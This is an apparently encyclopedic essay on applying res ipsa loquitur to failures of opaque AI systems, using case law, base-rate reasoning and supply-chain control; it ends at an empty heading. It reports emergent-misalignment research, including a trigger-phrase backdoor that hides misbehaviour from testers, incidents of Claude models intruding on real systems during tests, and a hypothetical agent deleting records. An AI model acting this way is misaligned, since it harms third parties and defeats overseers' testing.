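# Critiques of applying res ipsa loquitur to opaque AI system failures

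## What res ipsa loquitur requires, and the case for using it on AI

Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", is a rule of accident law in common-law countries that lets a court treat an accident as evidence of the defendant's negligence if certain conditions hold. The phrase entered negligence law in an English case of 1863, and American courts widely adopted it. Courts have usually applied the rule to falling objects, vehicle crashes and surgical instruments left inside patients. Some lawyers now propose applying it to harms from opaque AI systems, meaning those whose particular outputs nobody, including their makers, can fully explain.

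Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A person who sues for it must normally show it is more likely than not that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused actual harm by doing so. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, so the claimant does not have to prove breach. American product liability law is still called "strict", but Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that it has drifted back towards negligence for claims about design and warnings. Someone hurt by badly designed software may therefore still have to prove a lack of reasonable care, even in a product liability claim.

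Opacity makes breach hard to prove. *Res Ipsa Loquitur* (Kahn and Lopatka, 2020) gives the economists' version of the test, under which a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost B is less than PL, the probability of the accident times the size of the loss. If $1,000 of extra testing would remove a 1% chance of a $500,000 injury, the expected saving is $5,000 and a reasonable company would do the testing. Normally the claimant has to name the precaution that the defendant should have taken. Dickinson imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between subsystems. Each would call for a different precaution, and even a claimant with full access to the neural network might be unable to choose between them. Maroudas (2024) similarly argues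 that in German and Greek medical liability law, the fault principle protects patients adequately for now, but the rule that the patient must prove fault does not.

An example from Kahn and Lopatka shows why a court might relax that demand. Suppose a defendant could have taken three precautions, all worth their cost, and skipping any one of them would have produced the accident. On the evidence, each omission has a 30% chance of being the cause. The defendant's negligence is then 90% likely to have caused the harm, but no single omission is more than 50% likely to be the cause, so a court that insists on a named omission will find for the defendant. The example fits opaque systems well, except that it assumes only a 10% chance of a blameless cause, which is a lot to assume about a learned system.

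### The conditions

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of a flour dealer's shop and knocked down Byrne, who was walking along the public street below. Byrne did not know why the barrel fell, and Boadle, the dealer, argued that he could not be liable without direct evidence of carelessness. Chief Baron Pollock disagreed, observing that courts had sometimes held that "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence".

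Two years later, another English court set out conditions for applying the doctrine, in a case about sugar that fell from a hoist at a London dock. American courts developed a similar test. The American Law Institute later set out that test twice in its Restatements, which summarise the case law and carry great weight with judges but don't bind them.

| Formulation | Kind of accident | Link to the defendant |
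|---|---|---|
| *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865) | Does not happen "in the ordinary course of things" if those in charge take proper care | The defendant or its servants had the management of the thing |
| Traditional American test | Ordinarily does not happen without somebody's negligence | The defendant had exclusive control of the thing, and no voluntary act of the claimant contributed |
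| Restatement (Second) of Torts § 328D (1965) | "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence" | The evidence sufficiently eliminates other responsible causes, and the negligence falls within the defendant's duty to the claimant |
| Restatement (Third), Physical and Emotional Harm § 17 (2010) | "ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence of a class of actors" | The defendant is the relevant member of that class |

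Under *Scott*, the accident is reasonable evidence of carelessness only "in the absence of explanation by the defendants". The later versions differ from *Scott* in two ways that matter for AI. Neither Restatement's text mentions exclusive control, though many courts still recite it. And § 17 requires that the accident be of a kind that usually results from carelessness, which isn't true of every accident that is rare when people take care.

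### What the rule does at trial

Kahn and Lopatka report that in the great majority of American states, meeting the conditions permits the jury to infer negligence but does not require it to, even if the defendant offers no evidence. A few states treat the rule as a rebuttable presumption, so a defendant who offers no evidence loses automatically. Even in those states, the claimant usually keeps the burden of persuading the jury once the defendant has responded. Dickinson, who recommends res ipsa as one of several existing tools for AI harms, describes it as shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, which is a stronger rule than most American claimants would get.

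English courts give the doctrine even less weight. In *Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority* (1998), a man developed a serious neurological defect that nobody could explain after a spinal anaesthetic for ankle surgery. Lord Justice Hobhouse said that res ipsa loquitur was not a principle of law and raised no presumption. He regarded it as a guide to whether the claimant had made out a case to answer, of little use once both sides had called their experts. English courts still use the underlying reasoning, however. In *Thomas v Curley* (2013), a surgeon injured a patient's bile duct, well away from the site of an uncomplicated operation. The Court of Appeal held that the injury called for an explanation, but insisted that its approach had nothing to do with res ipsa loquitur.

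Kahn and Lopatka doubt that the American version adds much either, because judges already tell jurors that they may rely on circumstantial evidence. They gave test readers three invented cases, one strong for the claimant, one strong for the defendant and one close, and added a res ipsa instruction for half of the readers. Claimants did better with the instruction in two of the three cases, but the results were inconclusive, and they found no sign that the instruction reduced confusion. If that is right, the rule mainly helps a claimant by getting an unexplained accident past the judge and in front of a jury. That could still determine whether the victim of an opaque system gets a trial or a settlement.

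An older justification for the rule applies less well to AI. Courts used to say that the rule pressures defendants who know what happened to explain it. Modern disclosure rules have weakened that argument, and the developer of an opaque system may have no explanation to give.

### The closed warehouse

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) makes the most developed argument for applying the rule to autonomous machines. Casey was responding to scholars who thought self-driving cars were too complex for negligence law and wanted strict liability or a new scheme instead. He argued that nobody needs to find the faulty line of code. Opaque software is like Boadle's warehouse, which Byrne could not see into, but a barrel landing in the street was enough evidence of negligence.

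The argument depends heavily on data recording. An autonomous car needs cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to drive, and these leave a detailed record of the moments before a crash. Investigators reconstruct the crash from that record and look first for carelessness by any human involved. If they find none, they infer that the car's part in the accident came from negligence or a defect. If the cause is still unknown, an injured cyclist or pedestrian can bring a case unless the evidence shows that they alone were to blame. The manufacturer must then produce evidence to clear itself or risk losing. The remaining cases are collisions between two automated vehicles with no apparent cause. Casey expects very few of these and thinks that companies and insurers, not victims, would end up arguing over them.

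He takes his statement of the conditions from a different Restatement provision, § 3 of the volume on product liability. That section contains the malfunction doctrine, which allows a court to infer a defect from the way a product failed without identifying the defect. His "robot ipsa loquitur" therefore combines a rule about negligence with a rule about defective products.

For precedent, Casey cites cases about aircraft autopilots, escalators and a surgical robot, and especially the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. The plaintiffs there never isolated a software error, and in 2013 a federal court in California refused to end the case on that ground. Relying on an earlier article by the law professor David Vladeck, Casey also says an Oklahoma jury applied res ipsa when it awarded $3 million. In the federal case, however, the judge relied on the driver's testimony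 and a good deal of expert evidence, not just the accident itself, to support the inference that the car had kept going despite her braking. Toyota's throttle software was also conventional code. A car that speeds up while the driver brakes has plainly malfunctioned, which is harder to say of a learned system that misjudges a difficult scene.

### The California crashes

Casey's main evidence that the method already works comes from California, which has required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report collisions since 2014. By September 2018 there had been at least 120 collisions, and the vehicle was in autonomous mode in 86 of them. According to Casey, none of the 86 went to trial, and authorities determined fault in every one without examining the software. They found the automated system at fault in two of them.

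He concedes that none of these findings formally used res ipsa loquitur. The manufacturers also wrote the reports, so such lopsided results call for some caution. Settlements can also leave a company's negligence undecided, as happened after one of the crashes, which led to what he believes was the first lawsuit to accuse a robot of negligence. In December 2017 a Cruise car travelling at 12 miles per hour in San Francisco began a lane change, abandoned it and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, who sued General Motors, Cruise's owner, and soon settled.

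Detailed logs and ordinary traffic rules largely made it possible to assign fault in these cases. A 2019 report that Casey cites describes a human driver rear-ending a Cruise car stopped at a stoplight. Anyone can assign fault for that without understanding the car's opaque software. The California investigators also had something close to a film of the event, while Byrne had little evidence beyond the barrel and his sore shoulder. Their success is therefore better evidence for the value of good records than for drawing inferences when records are missing.

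This ratio weakens the case for applying the doctrine. If the automated system was not at fault in 84 of 86 crashes, about 98%, then a crash alone is very little evidence against it. A barrel in the street is evidence of negligence at the warehouse, but on these figures an autonomous car's crash is more likely to be the result of somebody else's driving. Casey's method deals with this by ruling out human carelessness first, but the argument then depends mostly on that step. A claimant could also rely on a narrower kind of accident, such as a car steering into a barrier on an empty road. That seems to me the better approach, but two at-fault cases are far too few to show what usually causes such accidents.

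Showing that a system was at fault also does not show that its developer was negligent. When a human driver runs a red light, the mistake and the carelessness are usually the same act, but when an automated system runs one, any carelessness would have been by the people who designed, tested or supervised it months earlier. Nilsson's complaint did not draw this distinction and alleged that the car itself drove negligently.

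Interpreting even a good recording requires knowing what to expect of the machine. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief watched dashcam footage of her emerging from the dark and concluded that no driver could have stopped in time. But the car also had radar and lidar, which work in the dark, and investigators later blamed Uber. Casey concludes that courts should judge robots by what robots can do. Dickinson, however, thinks even a detailed investigation of the crash may not distinguish poor human oversight from inadequate sensor programming or a wider flaw in the system.

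### In court since 2019

No 2025 or 2026 decision has come to light that formally applies res ipsa loquitur to a learned system. The largest recent award rested on other grounds. In February 2026 a federal judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a 2019 Florida crash that killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend, according to the OECD's *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury had found Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system partly responsible. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla had falsely marketed the feature, according to a press report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Court Rules Tesla Cars Defective and Negligent*. Res ipsa is meant to let plaintiffs proceed without alleging specific conduct of this kind.

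Claimants' lawyers seem to be working the same way. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises other lawyers on suing Waymo and never mentions the doctrine. He recommends pleading particular failures, such as poor supervision of the staff who assist cars remotely or inadequate validation before launch, alongside product defect claims. His first step is a letter demanding that Waymo preserve sensor data and remote-assistance logs. He adds that account holders must take their injury claims to arbitration, which keeps many passengers' cases away from the courts that might develop the doctrine. There may also be less pressure to use the doctrine against Waymo, because the company has accepted in advance that it is liable for its driving system's operation, according to the Changing Lanes newsletter article *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*.

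### Chatbots and diagnostic tools

Much of what helped in California is absent when the system produces text or a diagnosis. A chatbot's log can preserve a whole conversation, but there is no highway code for deciding which party was in the wrong. Dickinson mentions Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT falsely said had gone to prison for bribery. The false statement in such a case is on the screen, but even a perfect transcript does not settle whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent such statements.

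Medicine seems more promising because courts have long drawn inferences of negligence for patients who were unconscious when they were harmed. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man went into hospital with two stiff fingers and came out with four and a useless hand, and Lord Justice Denning thought the hospital had to explain why. A diagnostic tool might make an equally glaring error. Researchers found one in a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk because the hospitals in its training data had sent them straight to intensive care. But the cause of that error was traceable, so a patient harmed by such a model could plead a specific failure to check the data. Res ipsa is harder to apply to a more ordinary error by an opaque tool, such as a missed tumour with no explanation. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith doubted in *Delaney v Southmead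 Health Authority* that the doctrine helps much in medical claims, because unexpected results often occur without negligence. The same applies to diagnostic tools, since even a carefully built one will miss some tumours.

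## Known error rates and the inference of negligence

Every learned system has a base rate of errors, meaning how often a given kind of error happens across all its uses. Care can lower that rate but rarely to zero, and the main objection to applying res ipsa loquitur to opaque systems rests on this fact. Any particular error may have happened despite the developer's care. The error alone therefore does not make negligence probable, so the doctrine's first condition is not met.

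The first premise is hard to dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must produce false output on some inputs, though it does not establish how many errors must remain. The second premise is true of almost any accident, including Byrne's, since a barrel can fall without anyone being careless. The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because it also depends on how much more often the error happens when developers are careless.

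### Rare accidents and negligent ones

Courts have sometimes confused the claim that an accident is rare when people take care with the claim that it is probably due to negligence when it happens. Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, found both claims in decisions of the Oregon Supreme Court. In *Brannon v Wood* (1968), a man went into hospital to have a tumour removed and came out paralysed from the waist down, after emergency measures to stop bleeding near his spinal cord. The court refused to apply res ipsa, holding that the test was whether negligence was a more likely cause than anything else, not whether the injury was rare.

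Three years later, in *Dacus v Miller*, the same court heard the case of a patient whose face was partially paralysed after ear surgery. Experts described damage to the facial nerve as a rare but inherent risk of the operation. This time the court accepted testimony that the injury did not ordinarily occur when surgeons took care, although the patient lost on another point. The reasoning in *Dacus* would cover almost any mistake by a good AI system, because a system that is right 99% of the time rarely errs.

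Kaye used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to show what this reasoning leaves out. If N stands for negligence, R for reasonable care and E for the error, then:

P(N|E) = P(N) × P(E|N) ÷ [P(N) × P(E|N) + P(R) × P(E|R)]

P(N|E) is the chance that the defendant was negligent, given the error. P(N) is that chance before considering the error, and P(R) is 1 − P(N). P(E|N) is the chance of the error if the defendant was negligent, and P(E|R) is the chance of the error if the defendant took reasonable care. The court in *Dacus* relied on P(E|R) being small. But a small P(E|R) proves little if P(E|N) is almost as small, or if negligence was very unlikely to begin with.

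Suppose that 10% of the developers of a type of diagnostic tool are careless, and that their tools miss 3% of tumours while careful developers' tools miss 1%. If hospitals use the tools equally, then out of 100,000 tumours the careless developers' tools will examine 10,000 and miss 300, while the careful developers' tools will examine 90,000 and miss 900. Only 300 of the 1,200 misses, or 25%, involve a careless developer. Carelessness caused only about 200 of those 300, because careful developers' tools would have missed about 100 of the same 10,000 tumours. A claimant has to prove causation as well as breach, so the relevant figure is 200 out of 1,200, or about 17%, which is far short of the 50% that the claimant must exceed.

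The result changes completely for some other errors. In each row of this table, 10% of developers are careless.

| Error rate with care | Error rate without care | Chance that the developer was careless | Chance that carelessness caused the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 25% | 17% |
| 1 per million | 100 per million | 92% | 91% |
| 1 per million | 2 per million | 18% | 9% |

The two errors in the lower rows are equally rare when developers take care, but only one of them is good evidence of negligence. If 10% of developers are careless, carelessness has to make an error more than 11 times as likely before it is more likely than not the cause. A court therefore needs to know what kind of failure occurred, which it can't learn from the system's overall accuracy.

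All these rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Casey's California crash data, for example, do not compare careful developers with careless ones. The results also depend heavily on the starting figure of 10%. If half of developers were careless, the first row would give a 75% chance of carelessness and exactly a 50% chance that carelessness caused the miss, which is still just short of enough. Kaye warned against assuming that carelessness is uncommon, because the usual practice of a whole trade can fall below reasonable care.

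He also argued that jurors should consider what evidence the claimant has failed to produce. In one of his examples, a light aircraft disappears in fair weather and a passenger's widow asks the jury to infer that the pilot was negligent. She could have called the airport worker who was dispensing fuel when the pilot took off, but did not, which suggests that the testimony would not have helped her. Suppose that half of such pilots are negligent, and that claimants are three times as likely to lack direct evidence when the pilot was careful. Negligence is then the more probable explanation only if it makes a crash more than three times as likely. If nobody could have obtained better evidence, jurors have no reason to count its absence against the claimant.

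Opaque AI falls somewhere between these situations. Even if nobody can explain a particular output, a claimant who sues can usually demand the developer's test results and internal messages about the release. A claimant who has read them and still can't point to anything careless has a weaker case than Byrne, who had no such documents to examine.

### Human lapses and design choices

The objection may seem to rule out inferring negligence from human mistakes too, since careful people also make them at some rate. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, cites an estimate that drivers make one error every two miles. Yet courts do not excuse a driver who runs a red light just because good drivers occasionally do so. Grady calls this a compliance error: an inadvertent failure to take a precaution that the law requires repeatedly, such as looking out for pedestrians or counting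 surgical sponges. Nobody can do these things perfectly for a lifetime. But a court cannot tell whether a particular lapse was one of the few that even a careful person would make, so it treats nearly all of them as negligent.

According to Grady, courts have strong grounds to infer negligence from an accident when compliance errors are common relative to accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. He compares a commercial aircraft that vanished on its way from Alaska to Seattle with a crab boat that sank, both in good weather. A court let the claim against the airline go to a jury in 1951, but in 1965 another court found too little evidence against the boat's owners. Airliners have so much safety equipment that a crash often means somebody failed to inspect or monitor it. A crab boat had much less equipment to neglect and could sink in many ways without anyone being at fault.

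The strength of the inference therefore changes as a technology develops. Early aircraft often crashed for reasons nobody could have prevented. Radar prevented some of those crashes but also gave pilots a screen they could forget to check, so an unexplained crash became better evidence of negligence. Later automation may weaken the inference again if it reduces forgetting more than it reduces unavoidable accidents. Grady supports this account with a selection of decided cases, not a count of what caused the accidents, but the account fits the pattern of decisions better than a simple appeal to rarity.

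His distinction is also a response to the comparison with human drivers. When a model misreads a scan, a court has to weigh the costs and benefits of the developer's earlier choices, because the error did not come from forgetting to do something. The developer can therefore argue that the error rate was not worth reducing further, which is not a defense available to a driver who runs a red light.

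But people who run AI systems have many routine tasks they can forget, such as checking that a new version passed its tests, responding to alerts and keeping backups. If a lapse in one of these causes harm, a court can treat it much like a surgeon's failure to count sponges. A diagnostic model with many unexplained errors is closer to the crab boat. As models improve and fewer errors are unavoidable, an unexplained failure could become stronger evidence that somebody neglected a routine precaution, even though failures would be rarer.

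### Errors that a developer could have avoided

A developer's decision to release a system whose error rate it has measured may itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a court can find a breach of duty in releasing a model whose remaining risks are unreasonably large. Whether those risks are unreasonable depends partly on how cheaply the developer could have reduced them.

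How strongly a language model's false statement suggests negligence depends on the type of falsehood. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied "arbitrary" facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model cannot work out from the rest of its training data. They proved that a model whose probabilities are well calibrated, in a sense they define for text generation, will state falsehoods about such facts at a rate close to the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This holds even if the data contain no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get roughly 20% wrong. They found no similar statistical reason for initial training to produce errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the details of well-known books. An invented reference to a famous book is therefore somewhat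 better evidence against a developer than a wrong birthday, though it could still have a cause that reasonable care would not have removed.

The later stages of development add errors that look easier to avoid. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that falsehoods persist because most evaluations penalise a model for admitting uncertainty, so developers end up with models that guess. They recommend changing how existing benchmarks score such answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reviews research reporting that larger models also have some usable information about their own uncertainty. A claimant could therefore argue that the developer should have trained its model to decline more questions. That would avoid even some of the errors in the birthday example, because the mathematical limit applies only when a model answers. The developer could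 reply that users would also lose many correct answers. It could add that its competitors train for the same benchmarks, but on Kaye's account a common practice is not necessarily a reasonable one.

Differences between products can also suggest that errors were avoidable. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October 2026, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

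If the chatbots were asked the same questions, a product that got one in ten wrong must have correctly answered at least 70% of the questions missed by a product that got one in three wrong. That is fairly good evidence that most of the weaker product's errors were avoidable. It doesn't show that avoiding them was worth the cost, or that the developer was careless at the time. A claimant who can say what the better product did differently, such as consulting official election websites, can also plead that specific precaution and has less need for res ipsa.

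Comparisons are much less useful when the systems are about equally good. Two cancer-detection tools may each be 99% accurate but fail on different patients, because they learned from different data and classify borderline cases differently. A patient whose tumour was missed could then nearly always find a rival tool that would have caught it, whichever tool the hospital had bought, so neither tool can set the standard of care for the other. Human doctors are an awkward standard too, since these tools can detect patterns and make mistakes that no doctor would.

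One can accept all this and still treat a serious medical error by an AI system as prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning enough for the patient to win unless the hospital rebuts it. The main argument for this is that the alternatives are worse. Without the inference, a patient may have no claim at all, or only a claim against a doctor for following advice that was usually right.

That is a good reason to want a route to compensation, but it is not evidence of how the error happened. A missed tumour is serious because it harms the patient, however carefully the developer built the tool. Judges would probably limit such a rule to errors that seemed indefensible, so patients and hospitals would struggle to predict who would win or to settle claims beforehand.

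### A narrower rule for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan wants to keep the inference but limit it to clear misbehaviour. He would bring a version of the malfunction doctrine into negligence law and apply it in two situations. In the first, a model behaves much as a human would when committing a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong such as fraud). In the second, it violates a clear expectation of safety that its user or a third party legitimately holds. His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that endorses the delusions of an evidently psychotic user.

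A claimant who proved such a malfunction could go to the jury without further evidence of breach. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably taken reasonable care. Under either version, the claimant would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the harm.

He reasons that egregious behaviour strongly suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He thinks claimants need the help because AI companies have far more technical knowledge than anyone else, and many of the outside experts who might testify used to work for those companies or depend on them for access to models.

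The base-rate objection still partly applies. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might encourage self-harm in a handful of conversations even after its developer had tested it thoroughly, and Ramakrishnan does not estimate how much carelessness raises that number. But developers know about this danger and can test for it, so it is reasonable to think that carelessness makes a large difference. The inference of negligence would be weaker for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had observed before.

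His rule gives the right result for an ordinary missed tumour. A radiologist who overlooks one may be negligent but has not committed a crime or an intentional tort, and nobody who knows that a tool misses 1% of tumours can legitimately expect it to find them all. The patient would therefore have to prove negligence in the usual way, whereas a rule based on the seriousness of the error would require the hospital to answer the claim. The error might qualify as a malfunction if the tool's maker had promised that it would flag every mass above a certain size and it missed a very large one, because the patient could then point to a clear expectation that the tool had not met.

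Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that can act on its computers, to maintain a customer database. An employee asks the agent to correct an address, and it deletes all of that customer's records. Both approaches would probably let the customer raise an inference of negligence. Ramakrishnan's comparison with deliberate wrongdoing is hard to apply here, because a human who destroyed the records might well be committing a crime if they did it on purpose, but not if they misunderstood the request. His other test is easier to apply, because anyone would expect a change of address to leave the rest of the account intact. The probabilities could also support the claim if limiting the agent's permissions and requiring human approval would reduce such deletions from 100 per million tasks to one, as in the second row of the table.

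Even so, the customer might not win. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, and a court might treat lost records as that kind of loss. The customer may also have little need for an inference, since the lack of an approval step or a backup is a specific failure that a lawyer can describe without explaining the model. And 92% would be the chance that somebody was careless, who could be the developer that trained the agent or the company that gave it permission to delete records.

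## Exclusive control when several parties shape a system

The exclusive control condition is meant to connect the negligence to a particular defendant, since a plaintiff cannot win by proving only that somebody was careless. This connection was easy to show in Byrne v Boadle because the barrel fell from Boadle's own window. It is harder to show for most AI systems because they pass through several companies before they cause harm.

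In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose language model and releases it. A smaller company, the fine-tuner, trains it further on emergency-department records to triage patients by how urgently they need a doctor. A hospital buys and deploys the resulting tool. One evening a woman arrives with chest pain and a numb left arm. The tool puts her in the least urgent category, the clinician on duty accepts this, and she waits five hours while a heart attack permanently damages her heart. When investigators later enter the same details, the tool nearly always rates her as urgent. Nobody can explain why it failed to do so that evening.

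Each party had some power to prevent this.

| Party | Can change | Can test | Can log | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | General training and built-in safeguards | General behaviour, including answers to medical questions | Requests that pass through its own servers | Access through its own servers |
| Fine-tuner | Triage training data and instructions | The adapted model, on past patients | Its tests, and live use if the contract allows | Its own service |
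| Hospital | Which patients the tool assesses, and who checks the result | Accuracy on its own patients, before and after launch | Inputs, outputs and staff responses | The tool, at any time |
| Clinician | The decision about this patient | The advice, against the patient's symptoms | Reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice | Only their own reliance on it |

The developer's powers depend largely on how it releases the model. If it publishes open weights, anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run or retrain their own copy. The developer cannot see how the hospital uses that copy, or correct or withdraw it. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access through its servers can monitor requests, block some of them, replace the model with a newer version and close the fine-tuner's account. It may also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which case the fine-tuner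 supplies examples but never handles the weights. Server access gives the developer more control on the evening of the accident, but it also adds a possible cause, because an update to the underlying model could have changed the tool's behaviour without the hospital noticing.

### Negligence by someone else

In Kahn and Lopatka's example of three skipped precautions, the claimant could add three 30% chances up to 90% because one defendant was responsible for all three. Suppose instead that the developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital each skipped one precaution. There is still a 90% chance that somebody's negligence caused the harm, but only a 30% chance that any particular defendant's did. The patient therefore loses against all three on the ordinary standard of proof. A rule that let her win against any one of them would be wrong about that defendant more often than right.

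American courts have long accepted this objection. In *Zentz v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1952), the California Supreme Court reviewed the state's earlier decisions and concluded that the doctrine ordinarily does not apply if the negligence was equally likely to be someone else's.

Giving the woman's details to the original model could help identify who was responsible. If it handles them correctly, suspicion falls on the fine-tuner. But training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, which makes blame harder to assign. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for computer code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On eight selected questions about unrelated matters, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the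 original model's. Some misaligned answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as their content. Training on the same code did not produce it when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Its other misbehaviour hardly ever appeared without that phrase, so a hospital could test such a model at length and find nothing wrong.

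Betley and colleagues published a further version of the work in *Nature* in 2026, reporting that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open-weight models on narrow sets of harmful advice, including bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time.

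These researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, so their results do not show that ordinary hospital records would have a similar effect. But the results make it easier for each company to blame the other. The developer can argue that its model was safe until somebody retrained it. The fine-tuner can argue that it taught the model only about triage, and that the developer sold a model whose behavior narrow training could disrupt. Even if both are right about the facts, a court would still not know whether either had failed to take reasonable care.

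### Control as a clue

William Prosser, who drafted the relevant part of the Second Restatement, thought the phrase "exclusive control" misleading. In his *Handbook of the Law of Torts* he suggested dropping the idea of control and asking whether the defendant would be responsible for any negligence connected with the apparent cause. Under § 328D of that Restatement, the evidence need only sufficiently eliminate other responsible causes, and exclusive control is one way to show this. Many courts that still use the phrase also look at who had control when the negligence happened, which may be long before the injury. A developer therefore cannot avoid the doctrine simply because it handed over its model months earlier. Kahn and Lopatka find this flexibility sensible but point out that it makes "exclusive control" redundant.

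*Zentz* shows how a claimant can use the flexible version against one company in a supply chain. About an hour after a bottler's driver put a bottle of Coca-Cola in a restaurant cooler, it exploded and cut Mary Zentz's arm. The court allowed the inference of negligence although the bottler no longer had the bottle and had not made the glass. Nobody seemed to have disturbed the bottle in the cooler, so mishandling after delivery was unlikely. The bottler was also responsible for discovering flaws that a reasonable inspection would reveal, even if another company had caused them.

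This duty to inspect is promising for opaque systems. If reasonable testing by the fine-tuner would have exposed the fault, the fine-tuner was negligent not to find it, and the patient need not prove who introduced it. But in the triage case, the tool gave the right answer on nearly every later attempt. Careful testing by every party could miss a fault that appears once in several thousand patients.

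### The hospital's off switch

The patient could try to avoid these disputes by suing only the hospital. The hospital decides where and when staff use the tool, and it can turn the tool off at any time and should do so if it begins to doubt the tool's accuracy. It is already liable for the mistakes of the specialists it employs, and it would be odd if it could avoid liability by replacing a specialist with software.

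The hospital will reply that it cannot examine the model and relies on the developer to monitor and update it. The developer will reply that it never saw the patient and that the hospital chose how to use the tool. If a court accepts both replies, neither has exclusive control and the patient may recover nothing.

The off switch also makes the hospital responsible only for using a tool after warning signs, and there may have been none before the first serious failure. The hospital's duty to its patients is a better basis for the claim. In *Cassidy*, the man who left hospital with a useless hand did not have to show which member of staff had been careless, because the hospital was liable for all of them. If hospitals were equally liable for their software suppliers, Prosser's question would be easy to answer. Since *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a hospital can be liable in English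 law for the negligence of an independent contractor to whom it delegates part of a patient's care, but it is uncertain whether a company that supplies a triage model would count as one.

### Making everyone explain

California went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with a pain in his shoulder, which later became partly paralysed. He could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had any control over his body while he was unconscious could be called on to explain their conduct. The California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949) records that a judge sitting without a jury then found against all the defendants. Those present had testified that they saw nothing that could have caused the injury.

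*Ybarra* is difficult to extend to companies that never worked together. In *Zentz*, the California Supreme Court called *Ybarra* an unusual situation and explained it by the defendants' superior knowledge and the patient's decision to submit himself to their care. The hospital and the clinician fit that description reasonably well. The developer and the fine-tuner know more about the model than the patient does, but she did not put herself in their care, and neither of them could watch what the others did. With open weights, the developer may not know that the hospital exists. Requiring all four to explain the failure might produce useful test records, but they could just as easily answer truthfully that they don't know what caused it.

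*Gilbert v. Korvettes, Inc.* is a closer parallel. An escalator in a department store trapped a child's foot, and part of a toe had to be amputated. The store's employees started, stopped and cleaned the escalator and checked it daily. Another company had built and installed it and had a contract to service it weekly. The trial judge told the jury that it could hold both companies liable if they had "joint exclusive control". On appeal in 1974, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court treated control as one factor in deciding what duty a defendant owed and whether to infer negligence.

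The store and the service company were separate businesses, but both had regular access to the same machine and a duty to keep it safe. A hospital and a fine-tuner that updates its tool every month are in much the same position, unlike a developer that published the weights a year earlier and has had nothing to do with the tool since.

### Concentrated control

The objection is much weaker when one company trains, configures and runs the system. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The owner of one of those systems would have no hospital or clinician to rule out, and the main question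 about control would be who had configured the test.

The owner would also have little need for res ipsa, because a known misconfiguration is direct evidence of a specific failure. A claimant can argue that whoever set up the test should have checked the connection. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Res ipsa permits a similar inference, but jurors who already know about the faulty connection do not have to infer anything from the conduct itself.

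### Dividing responsibility

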